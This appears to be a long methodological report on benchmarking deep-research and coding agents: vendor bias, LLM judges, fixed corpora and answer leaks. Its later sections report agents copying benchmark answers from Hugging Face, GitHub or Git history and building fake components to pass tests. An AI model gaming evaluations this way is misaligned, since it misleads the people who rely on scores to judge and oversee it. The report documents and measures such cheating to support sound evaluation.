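A vendor that tests its own product against others has an interest in the result and makes most of the choices that affect it. Those choices can skew a comparison even when the vendor discloses them, as OpenAI's launch figures show. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions, deep research scored 26.6% and OpenAI's earlier model o1 scored 9.1%. But deep research is the only entry in the table that OpenAI marks as having browsing and Python, so the 17.5-point gap includes the effect of those tools as well as that of a better model.

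OpenAI also reported results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and several steps of reasoning. Deep research answered 67.36% correctly on a single attempt, compared with 63.64% for the previous best system. The older figure corresponds to 105 correct answers out of 165. With 165 questions, the standard error of a pass rate at this level is about 3.7 points, the same size as the lead. The two systems answered the same questions, which reduces the error in the difference, but the result is still weak evidence that deep research was better.

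A third figure, 72.57%, is the score when the most common answer from 64 attempts at each question is used. OpenAI labels it clearly, but quoting it as the product's score would overstate what a ChatGPT user gets from one query.

DRACO is a more ambitious comparison. Its builder, Perplexity, also had a product in it, and that product came first. Perplexity filtered and adapted the benchmark's 100 tasks, which span ten subject areas, from anonymised requests to its own deep-research service. A language model checks each report against a rubric written for that task, which lists specific criteria for factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citations.

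The benchmark has real safeguards. Perplexity chose complex tasks that could still be marked objectively, and graders have less freedom with a detailed rubric than when asked for an overall mark. Perplexity also published the tasks and rubrics, so others can look for criteria that favour one product and test their own agents.

These measures do not remove the advantage of choosing where the tasks come from. Perplexity's users ask questions they expect it to answer well, and its developers see such requests every day and improve the service with them in mind. Its product could be better prepared for these tasks than its rivals even if it had never been given any of them. However, the tasks resemble real work more than invented exam questions do, and they may even be the right sample for someone choosing a service for similar requests.

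Perplexity could also run the current version of its own product with full knowledge of its settings, while it knew its competitors' products only from outside. A vendor's figures can differ noticeably from an outsider's without any bad faith. When the Center for AI Safety ran GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, its result was 3.0 points below the one OpenAI reported, so a lead of that size in a vendor's own benchmark is little more than a tie.

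DRACO's ranking of the other companies' services is more trustworthy than Perplexity's first place, since Perplexity had less at stake in how the others were ordered. To check the first place, an independent group would have to collect new tasks from people who do not use Perplexity and run all the services on them. The group could no longer include OpenAI's o3-based service as ChatGPT offered it.

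### The grader as another moving part

Most deep-research benchmarks use a language model to judge the reports. DREAM, a 2026 framework for evaluating deep-research agents, compared three judge models. Both the agents' scores and their rankings changed with the judge.

If one judge is uniformly harsher than another, every score falls and the order stays the same. The order changes when judges disagree about particular kinds of report. In an invented example, a rubric has 40 criteria. Service A clearly meets 30 and half-meets 2, while service B clearly meets 27 and half-meets 8. A strict judge gives credit only for criteria that are clearly met, so A wins by 75% to 67.5%. A lenient judge also gives credit for the half-met criteria, so B wins by 87.5% to 80%. Running both services many more times would not settle which is better, because each judge would keep favoring the same service.

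DeepResearch Bench adds a second dependence. Its judge grades the agent's report and a reference report together, and the overall score is:

score = 100 × agent's grade ÷ (agent's grade + reference's grade)

A report as good as the reference scores 50, and one with a 10% higher grade scores only 52.4, so small differences in score can reflect fairly large differences in grade. Changing the judge affects both parts of the fraction. In the original paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and Google's deep-research service came first. That does not prove favouritism, since Google's reports may have been the best, but a judge from a company with no service in the ranking would have made the result easier to accept.

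Researchers can reduce the problem by grading the same reports with judge models from several vendors and claiming a win only if it holds under all of them. Having people grade a sample would show whether the judge models share a mistake, such as scoring longer reports higher.

Providers also retire the models that benchmarks use as judges. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API on January 14, 2027. A benchmark that uses either as its judge will need a new one, and scores from before and after the switch will not be comparable.

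Saved reports solve part of this problem. Suppose a service's 2025 reports scored 47 with the old judge, and its current reports score 55 with the new one. If the 2025 reports score 52 with the new judge, only three points of the eight-point gain come from better reports. This correction requires the saved 2025 reports, because the version of the service that wrote them is gone.

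## Testing deep-research agents on a fixed corpus

Researchers can regrade a service's saved reports, but they can't repeat the live searches behind them. Several groups have therefore built tests on a fixed corpus, a stored set of documents that every agent searches instead of the live web. These tests are much easier to repeat, but most commercial services can't be connected to them.

### Why a live-web score cannot be repeated

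Suppose a researcher asks an agent the question about vitamin D and falls once in March and again in June. By June, a journal may have published a new trial, a publisher may have blocked automated readers, and the search engine may rank a clinic's blog above the review article that the agent opened first in March. The agent could give a worse answer even though its model and harness have not changed.

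*ScholarGym* (2026) cites earlier work in which failed evaluations often resulted from sites blocking automated readers or pages timing out, rather than from the model. Grading is also vulnerable if the grader visits the cited pages, because they may have changed, moved or disappeared by then, as *LongSearchEval* (2026) warns.

Choosing questions with stable answers does not solve this. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) uses only such questions, but the search engine's choice and order of results still affect how many searches an agent needs. The paper recommends treating a score as an average over many states of the search engine. A live score therefore has a source of chance that a coding benchmark lacks:

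variance of a live score = variance between runs + variance from the choice of tasks + variance from the state of the search engine

Ten runs in one afternoon reduce only the variance between runs. The paper advises testing all agents within a short period. This helps if the agents share a search engine, but less if they are commercial services with separate indexes.

An agent's score on live web search also depends on its search engine. OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026) measures how much the engine contributes by keeping each model fixed and changing the search provider. It allows up to 25 search turns and uses a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI whose answers are short but hard to find.

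| Model | Perplexity search | Parallel search | Exa search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 86.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.0% | 56.0% | 68.4% |

With Perplexity's search, Opus 5 led Sol by 6.6 points. A study that paired Opus 5 with Exa and Sol with Perplexity would have found a tie. Parallel did better than Exa when used with Opus 5 but much worse than Exa when used with Luna, so no single correction for the search engine would work for every model. The number of questions per configuration ranged from about 100 to over 1,200, so the smaller gaps are unreliable. The models could read only excerpts from the results, so the gaps may differ for products that open whole pages.

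*SciHazard* (2026) stores each search response and reuses it when the same query comes up with the same settings. This suits a grading program that sends the same queries every time, but a new agent would phrase its queries differently, so most of them would still go to the live search engine.

Limiting results by date is not reliable either. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a model forecast the outcomes of 150 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With only a filter on publication dates, the model beat the market's earlier prices by 0.052 on the Brier score (the average squared error of a forecast) because newer content got through. It only matched the market when it used content stored before each cutoff.

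### How BrowseComp-Plus got its corpus

*BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, pairs OpenAI's BrowseComp questions with a fixed corpus. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and, in revised form, at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

One of the questions asks for a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. Further clues are that it has three co-authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom has a PhD. OpenAI had published the questions and answers without the supporting web pages, so the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for pages that supported each clue. The model failed to provide evidence for 124 questions. For another 137, the researchers could not download every page.

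Fourteen students spent over 400 hours reviewing the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and checked whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If evidence was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. Of the 1,005 questions, 830 passed.

The corpus also needed pages that could mislead an agent. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the researchers added the pages that Google returned for them. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 documents with evidence and 76 without.

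To check that the corpus was complete, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, and human reviewers confirmed that the other questions were answerable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may favour pages that o3 finds easily, which matters because o3 is also one of the models they tested. About a third of the original questions dropped out, many because the evidence was hard to collect, so the remaining questions may be easier to research.

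### One model with two retrievers

Each model in the table below received the same instructions and a search tool that returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The researchers then changed the retriever, the program that chooses and ranks the documents. BM25 matches words, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so it can find a relevant page that uses different words than the query.

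| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with BM25 | Searches per question | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 23.2 | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 25.9 | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 10.4 | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 7.4 | 28.7% | 6.0 |

Replacing BM25 with the better retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14.2 points and GPT-4.1's by 20.8, and both models needed fewer searches. GPT-5 beat o3 by 6.6 points when both used the same retriever, but o3 with the better retriever beat GPT-5 with BM25 by 7.6 points. The choice of search tool can therefore change which model scores higher, as Bragg and colleagues warned about closed services.

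The choice of retriever can also change which model wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-4.1 by 4.5 points with BM25 and lost by 6.8 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With 830 questions, both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce. Other researchers can repeat either comparison, but neither ranking holds for every retriever.

The scores do not predict live performance either. With Google's live search, GPT-5 reached 59.9%, between its two results on the corpus. The 2026 version also reports each model's accuracy without search. GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the questions correctly this way, which Chen and colleagues consider a possible sign that it was trained on BrowseComp.

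The harness still matters when everyone searches the same documents. A tool for opening whole documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. The results file from Tevatron, the project that hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, shows an even larger change. In August 2025, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B scored 29.2% at high reasoning effort with BM25, using 19 searches per question. A December entry with the same model, effort and retriever shows a score of 43.6%, with 47 searches per question. The harness column is blank in both entries, so outsiders cannot tell what changed.

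Chen and colleagues originally used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* now gives priority to the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, because GPT-4.1 may not remain available. Researchers can keep a copy of Qwen3-32B and use it to grade future answers in the same way. With either retriever, it scored GPT-5 about 1.6 points higher than GPT-4.1 did.

### Stored pages behind a live search engine

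*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 89 research tasks, such as finding the total number of recalls for a class of medical devices. The benchmark comes from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-assisted research, and is separate from Du and colleagues' similarly named DeepResearch Bench.

For each task, the company had typically stored between 10,000 and 111,000 web pages, depending on the task type. An agent reaches them through a tool called RetroSearch. When the agent sends a query, RetroSearch runs a live Google search, removes every result without a stored copy, has a model write new snippets from the stored text, and returns the list in Google's usual format. The agent then reads only stored pages.

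This fixes the pages but not their order, which still depends on Google's ranking on the day of the run. Bosse and colleagues assumed the effect was minimal and did not test it. *OWE-Bench* reports a similar bias in its own stored search, which slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent only after the cutoff date.

Bosse and colleagues ran 11 model configurations in a simple harness, with both live and stored pages.

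| Model | Score with live pages | Score with stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 |
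| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The live-web and stored-page rankings are similar, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.92, and scores averaged 0.03 lower with stored pages. The test separates strong models from weak ones in both settings but is less reliable for close comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.03 on the live web and trailed it by 0.07 on stored pages. Each configuration attempted each task only twice, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

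A page missing from the corpus can make a task impossible, or make it easier if the page would have misled the agent. Bosse and colleagues consider the second problem harder to prevent, because the many paths to a wrong answer are difficult to predict.

### Eleven products, each tested once

The company also tested 11 commercial products, including OpenAI Deep Research, Gemini Deep Research and Perplexity Deep Research. None of them could use RetroSearch, so staff ran them on the live web through their normal interfaces. They left out tasks that required blocking a page with the answer, and ran each product once on each of the remaining 66.

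OpenAI's service always asked a clarifying question, and the staff replied "You decide." They accepted Gemini's research plans unchanged. They then asked each product to put its answer into a standard format, which sometimes lost information. One product found 19 links but included only 17 in the formatted answer. The staff corrected such errors by hand where they noticed them.

ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary web search came first, ahead of OpenAI's slower deep-research service. If all 66 tasks were pass-or-fail, a score near 50% would have a standard error of 6.2 points. Some tasks give partial credit, so this figure is only a rough guide, but small differences between the products mean little.

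FutureSearch (2025) warned that the live results are "not stable over time". The company has since updated its tasks and its own agent, so new scores are not comparable with those in the paper. FutureSearch's *Deep Research Bench Leaderboard Goes Live* lists commercial products only for the May 2025 version. New models can still be tested on stored pages and added to the leaderboard, but the product results all date from spring 2025.

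### DeepResearchGym and DR3-Eval

Both of these tests ask agents for full reports, but their corpora differ greatly in size.

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers a search tool over two public collections. The English part of ClueWeb22-B has about 87 million frequently visited pages from 2022, and the selected part of FineWeb has over 180 million documents from a crawl in late 2024. The same query returns the same ranking every time, and researchers can install the whole system on their own machines.

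The researchers tested five open systems on 1,000 questions, first with each system's usual commercial search and then with the ClueWeb22 search. The main score measures how many key points from relevant pages appear in the report. It rose from 60.6 to 64.7 for GPT-Researcher and from 32.9 to 42.8 for OpenDeepSearch, and changed by about two points or less for the other three. The systems' order stayed broadly the same, although two that had been level with commercial search were 7.6 points apart with ClueWeb22.

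Part of the increase probably comes from the grading, because the key points come from pages in ClueWeb22. One question is why used car prices have increased. GPT-Researcher's report cites articles from April 2025 and gives new American tariffs as the main cause. The ClueWeb22 pages date from 2022 or earlier, so a report can lose points for using newer information.

The search a system used had little effect on average citation support, but it strongly affected whether the citations in its report on a given question supported the claims.

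*DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate small corpus for each of 100 tasks. Volunteers supplied real files, including documents, images and videos, and the researchers wrote questions that require information from both the files and the web. Each corpus contains pages that hold the necessary evidence, outdated or one-sided pages on the same topic, and irrelevant pages. The largest version has about 466 pages per task. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 70.7 to 65.6 when the corpus grew from 64,000 to 512,000 tokens, so a score is hard to interpret without the corpus size.

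Xie and colleagues compared stored and live search for two models on some of the English tasks.

| Measure | Qwen3-235B, stored | Qwen3-235B, live | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored | Gemini 2.5 Pro, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 48.3 | 48.0 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Information found on the web | 33.2 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Necessary sources cited | 36.3 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Instructions followed | 73.6 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 84.1 |

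The overall scores agree closely, partly because gains and losses cancel out. Xie and colleagues describe the citation results as particularly consistent, which is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Qwen3-235B's citation score fell by 8.3 points, the largest change for either model. The two models are also nine points apart, so the comparison provides little evidence that live search would preserve the ranking of models with closer scores.

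Results in *DR3-Eval* also depend on the retriever. The default retriever uses text-embedding-3-small, a model hosted by OpenAI. Replacing it with a retriever from Qwen lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's citation score by 12.4 points but GPT-4.1's by only 0.5. If OpenAI withdrew text-embedding-3-small, the original test could no longer be repeated.

Stored search can be harder or easier than live search. FutureSearch's agents usually scored lower with stored pages. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model scored moderately higher with stored results on tasks that rely on search, because the stored documents were already highly relevant.

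### Why closed services are left out

Fixed-corpus tests need agents whose search tool can be replaced. Developers can connect a model such as o3 to their own search tool through an API, as Chen and colleagues did. ChatGPT's deep research and similar services use the vendor's search tool, which users usually cannot replace with a stored corpus. Ning and colleagues therefore left the fixed-search columns blank for Perplexity's and OpenAI's systems.

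OpenAI's retired deep-research models came closer to allowing a fixed-corpus test because developers could give them a collection of files to search. Such a test would still have evaluated the API model rather than the service in ChatGPT. Even open agents can need changes before they can use a fixed corpus. Xie and colleagues, for example, had to install their own search component in DeerFlow.

The results of fixed-corpus tests therefore apply to models and open harnesses, and can be a poor guide to products built on the same models. In FutureSearch's simple harness, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same on the live web, but the products built on them performed very differently. ChatGPT with o3 did better than o3 in the simple harness, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse in Anthropic's own products, which apparently could not read PDFs.

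Equal budgets are also hard to arrange. *PatchScout* (2026) reports that Claude's research service does not show its token use or number of tool calls, and that Gemini's shows only total tokens. The researchers could not compare either service with their own system at the same token budget.

### What live tests can measure

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) argue in *LiveResearchBench* that deep-research agents should be tested on the live web because many real requests need current information. Their 100 tasks draw on a user survey and took over 1,500 hours of human work. Some tasks, such as a request for a history of artistic styles "up to the present", include a placeholder that the researchers replace with the test date. Such tasks are also harder for a model to answer from its training data.

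*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides evidence that a fixed set of questions can become less useful even if its corpus never changes. Agents can do well on older questions by guessing an answer from memory and searching only to confirm it. On questions about recent, obscure facts, their accuracy without search was below 2%. Their scores with search were also much lower than on older questions, and the ranking of the models changed.

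Live tests can also include the products themselves. Wang and colleagues tested 17 systems, among them deep-research agents from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI. They chose settings to maximize each system's performance and allowed retries after failed or poor attempts. GPT-5 with ordinary web search averaged 73.1 out of 100, while OpenAI's o3 deep-research model averaged 62.9. The two covered the requested topics about equally well, scoring 83.4 and 85.0. The o3 model's average was lower mainly because its reports left many claims without a source, and it scored only 30.9 on that measure.

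This information is useful to somebody choosing between the two systems in 2025, but it does not explain why GPT-5's citations were better.

Current questions are also harder to grade, because no fixed answer exists. In a task about the American market for business AI services, one checklist item is whether the report gives the market's size for 2024 and 2025, so a report with the wrong figures could pass. Wang and colleagues separately checked whether cited pages supported the claims, but only for three systems and two kinds of task. GPT-5's market reports averaged 65 citation errors, which suggests that a good coverage score is weak evidence of accuracy.

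Chen and colleagues accepted in their 2025 preprint that live tests may compare complete systems at a given time, but said these tests are not controlled experiments. Live tests therefore suit buyers choosing a product, while a fixed corpus is better for researchers running controlled experiments.

A research group with a new agent can collect both. It can run its harness and an open alternative on a fixed corpus, with the same model and retriever, to measure what the harness contributes. It can then run its agent and a commercial service on the live web during the same few days. As in the Notebook example, its harness could beat the open alternative while its agent loses to the commercial service.

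## Agents that find the test answers online or in the repository

An agent that searches the live web can find the benchmark itself. Researchers post many test sets, with their answers, on sites such as Hugging Face, and other people copy them to forums and study sites. Coding benchmarks built from real bugs have a similar weakness, because the software's developers have already fixed those bugs and published the fixes.

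A comparison is unfair when only one side can reach the answers. In the Notebook example, the commercial coding CLI fixed 51 of 100 bugs and Notebook fixed 58 under equal conditions. If the CLI could also search the web and found published fixes for 12 of the 49 bugs it had failed to fix, it would score 63 and look like the better agent. The research system gets the advantage instead if its command line has network access and the commercial product's does not.

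### Copies of test questions on Hugging Face

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, called this problem search-time contamination. It occurs when an agent's search returns material from the test set that gives clues to the answer. Training-data contamination is a separate problem, in which the model saw the test questions before the evaluation.

In one study, researchers ran three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and checked whether the pages each agent retrieved included Hugging Face copies of the benchmark. All three found a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, Perplexity's deep-research agent worked out an answer, saw that the copy gave a different one and submitted the copy's answer. Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the copies had raised the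 overall score by about half a point.

Half a point matters only when scores are close, but the agents were not equally exposed to the test answers. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The check also missed any copies on other sites.

### The 2026 study of medical benchmarks

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for leaks on the wider web and divides them into three types. In a metadata leak, the search results include a link to the benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions. In a question leak, a page the agent opens contains the question's wording or its source but not the answer. In an answer leak, the page contains both the question and its answer.

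The researchers used a list of address patterns to detect metadata leaks. For question leaks, they measured the longest passage shared by the page and the question, as a fraction of the question's length. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to identify answer leaks and instructed it not to count similar questions with different details. On one benchmark, about 95% of the answer leaks it reported were real. On another, which people had labelled independently, all its reports were correct, but it missed about a sixth of the leaks.

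Most of the study used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, because its complete search record is visible. Two of the researchers work at the Alibaba laboratory that makes the agent. The table shows how often Tongyi retrieved an answer and how it scored with and without web search.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
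| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, most on the HLE questions. This seems to be the difference between Tongyi's full score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions without a metadata leak. But the detector found answer leaks on only three of the 149 questions, so those leaks can account for at most two points. Metadata leaks alone are weak evidence of an advantage, since Tongyi did worse on the MedQA and MedMCQA questions that had them.

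The inflation may have been larger on MedMCQA, an older set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Tongyi correctly answered about 95% of the questions whose answers had leaked and about 85% of the rest. Its total score would have been about 2.5 points lower if it had also scored 85% on the leaked questions, and about 5.4 points lower if it had scored 72.5% on them, which was its average without search. By this rough estimate, leaked answers explain between a sixth and a third of the 14.9 points that Tongyi gained from search, and the rest could have come from ordinary research.

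### What outsiders can see of a commercial agent's search

The researchers also ran three commercial agents on the first 100 MedQA questions.

| Agent | Questions with an answer leak | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 60 | 97 | 99 |
| Step Deep Research | 9 | 92 | 93 |
| Valyu Deep Research, fast mode | 0 | Not available | 87 |

Gemini visited a page containing the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 questions. Search still added only two correct answers, because Gemini could already answer nearly all the questions without it. A weaker agent that found the same pages could have gained much more.

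Valyu had no leaks on MedQA, probably because it draws on selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, the paper's appendix reports that Valyu had leaks on 65 of 100 questions, although the main text gives 78%. PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract along with the question, so some of these "leaks" may just be successful research.

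Gemini shows outsiders only the addresses of the pages it visited and summaries of what it found there, so the researchers had to compare the questions with those pages and confirm the matches by hand. This check establishes that a page Gemini visited contained an answer, but not which search led to the page, how much of the page reached the model or whether the answer changed the model's response.

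With Tongyi's full record, researchers could compare its tentative answers before and after it retrieved a leaked answer, which nobody outside Google can do for Gemini. On MedQA, the tentative answer was correct in 8% of cases just before the retrieval and in 90% just after. The researchers counted steps without a tentative answer as wrong, which exaggerates the jump, but the record still shows when the answer changed.

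A vendor can check its own agent more thoroughly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lowers a BrowseComp score from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved check flagged 11 solutions for leaked answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agent still answered eight correctly, so a leaked answer in the record does not prove that the agent needed it.

### Fixes in a project's history

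SWE-bench Pro's public task files include each project's Git history, the record of every change to its code, and that history contains later versions of the project. An agent can therefore display the finished fix with an ordinary Git command, even without internet access.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by removing the later history and leaving the project's files unchanged. They used one harness, switched off internet access and ran each model on the benchmark five times. The table gives pass rates for seven of the models.

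| Model | Later history available | Later history removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 points |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | −0.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 points |

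Every model could see the repository's later history, which leaked answers, but only some used it much. Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by one point with that history and trailed it by 5.3 points without it. Running models under identical conditions therefore does not make a comparison fair if the benchmark leaks answers.

The harness can also determine how much a leak helps. Gupta and colleagues added an instruction to inspect a file's history before editing it, which is sensible advice for a programmer. With the later history available, the instruction raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%. The model scored 49.7% with that history removed. A research group could add similar advice to its own harness and wrongly attribute the extra 15 points to a better method.

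### Fixes on the public web

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) closed both routes to the test answers for its SWE-bench Pro runs. CAIS published examples of agents using these routes but no scores from before the change, so the effect on its results is unknown. It also warned that stronger models might find other ways around the restrictions.

While repairing the benchmark for SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks are 15.6% of the original benchmark, although some may have failed by chance, and the figure leaves out any tasks that the model newly solved. Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair project, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its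 failures into passes.

There is no overall comparison of V2 scores with and without the network restrictions. Comparing old scores with V2 scores would not isolate the restrictions' effect, because V2 also repaired faulty tasks, which raised scores.

Copying rates vary widely between studies. With an open network, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs on V2 and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Opus 4.8 at its highest effort retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. That figure comes from an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding product.

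The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found far fewer cases on SWE-bench Verified with older models. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that at least 0.1% of CAISI's logs contained a success that came from looking up newer code. The studies differ in models, tasks and definitions of copying, so a researcher cannot subtract one study's rate from a published score.

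### What the remedies cost

Blocking known sites is the easiest remedy and leaves most of the web available. But a blocklist is never complete, and blocking GitHub also removes documentation that an agent may legitimately need. Products also differ in the controls they offer. Perplexity's API let Han and colleagues block sites, permit only chosen sites or filter pages by date, while the other vendors' APIs offered too few controls for the same experiments.

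Removing a project's later history does little harm, provided the earlier history stays. CAIS replaced the entire history with a single entry, so its agents could not look up why somebody had written a line of code. Gupta and colleagues kept the changes made before the task's starting point. Neither approach blocks every way to find the answers. The model developer Poolside found its agent searching the history for solutions, which its *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes as only the shallowest of several layers of cheating.

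Stricter network limits can apply to only part of a run. On V2, the network is open while the software installs, but the agent can reach only the model's endpoint while it works. The network opens again for grading because 32 tasks download components during their tests.

The drawback is that an agent can't install a missing component while it works. On V2, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Opus 5 and Inkling responded by creating fake components that passed the tests in the agent's own workspace. To catch this, Dan and colleagues apply each agent's changes to a fresh copy of the project and grade them there. This requires another grading run and still misses a fake component included in the changes, so they audit the changes separately.

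A network limit on the researcher's machine does not stop a web tool that runs on the vendor's servers, so Dan and colleagues also turned off the web tools in Claude Code and Codex. This prevents the agents from using those tools to find the answers, but it means the products are tested without a feature their users have.

Checking transcripts doesn't change the product being tested, and it can reveal ways of finding the answers that nobody thought to block. But it takes more work and requires a full record of the run. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends giving the reviewing models the intended solution and examples of what counts as cheating. CAISI combines the judgements of several models, and people confirm the cases they flag. Even so, it treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds.

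Researchers must also decide how to score a run in which the agent found the answer online or in the repository. Counting it as a failure avoids a rerun but can be too harsh, since Anthropic's agent solved eight of 11 such questions when rerun without the leak. Rerunning the question with the source blocked is fairer but costs more. If only one of two agents keeps full records, auditing that agent alone would penalise it for having records to check.

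None of these measures removes answers that a model memorised in training. A fixed corpus prevents the agent from finding answers during the test, but it does not remove memorised ones either.

### When switching off search is fair

For a comparison of coding methods on published bugs, researchers should switch off web access for both agents. The tasks must be solvable offline. V2 meets this condition, since at least one frontier system solved each of its 642 tasks under the restrictions. Losing web access probably hurts the product little on such tasks, because CAISI found that agents in its evaluations used the internet mostly to install software packages, which researchers can install in advance. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline but allows package downloads and selected sites in its cybersecurity tests.

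For a company choosing a coding CLI, a test without web search would undervalue a product that searches well, because the company's programmers will use search to read documentation and learn about recent changes in other software. The company can keep search on and use bugs from its own private code, whose fixes are not on the web. If it has only public bugs, it can run each product with and without search. The difference in results will include both legitimate help and copied answers, and transcripts can give some idea of how much is copying.

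Switching off search makes little sense for a deep-research service, since searching is its main function. Researchers can instead write new questions and keep the answers private until every service has finished. This lets them compare services they can't audit, but it stops working once the answers are public.

Whatever setting they choose, evaluators have to report it beside the score. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading the other groups' transcripts. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify either setting.

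## What studies record about the commercial agents they test

Few published comparisons include transcripts like the ones CAISI used, and some report only a product's name and a score. Four sources from 2026 describe the commercial agents they tested more fully, though each leaves something out.

### Four accounts of a set-up

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code to inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks and report faults such as missing instructions and wrong answers. *BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) had one agent write a program from a specification and a second agent answer multiple-choice questions about the design using only the code. *SCIEXAM FOR ENSO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had twelve agents build mathematical models of El Niño from climate observations, and scored the models from 0 to 1 with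 hidden grading programs. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* ranks coding products on a combined index.

A dash in the table means that the source's description of its set-up omits the item. The last column covers Artificial Analysis's main results page, which refers readers to a separate page for its methods.

| Item | Wang, Bianchi and colleagues | Lin | Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Artificial Analysis |
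|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product version | Claude Code 2.1.96 | Claude Code 2.1.114, Codex CLI 0.124.0 | Claude Code 2.1.223 and 2.1.270, Codex 0.146.1 and 0.154.0, Antigravity 1.2.0 | — |
| Exact model | The alias "opus", reported as Opus 4.7 | Full identifiers, such as claude-opus-4-7 | Model names, such as Claude Opus 5 | Varies by listed variant |
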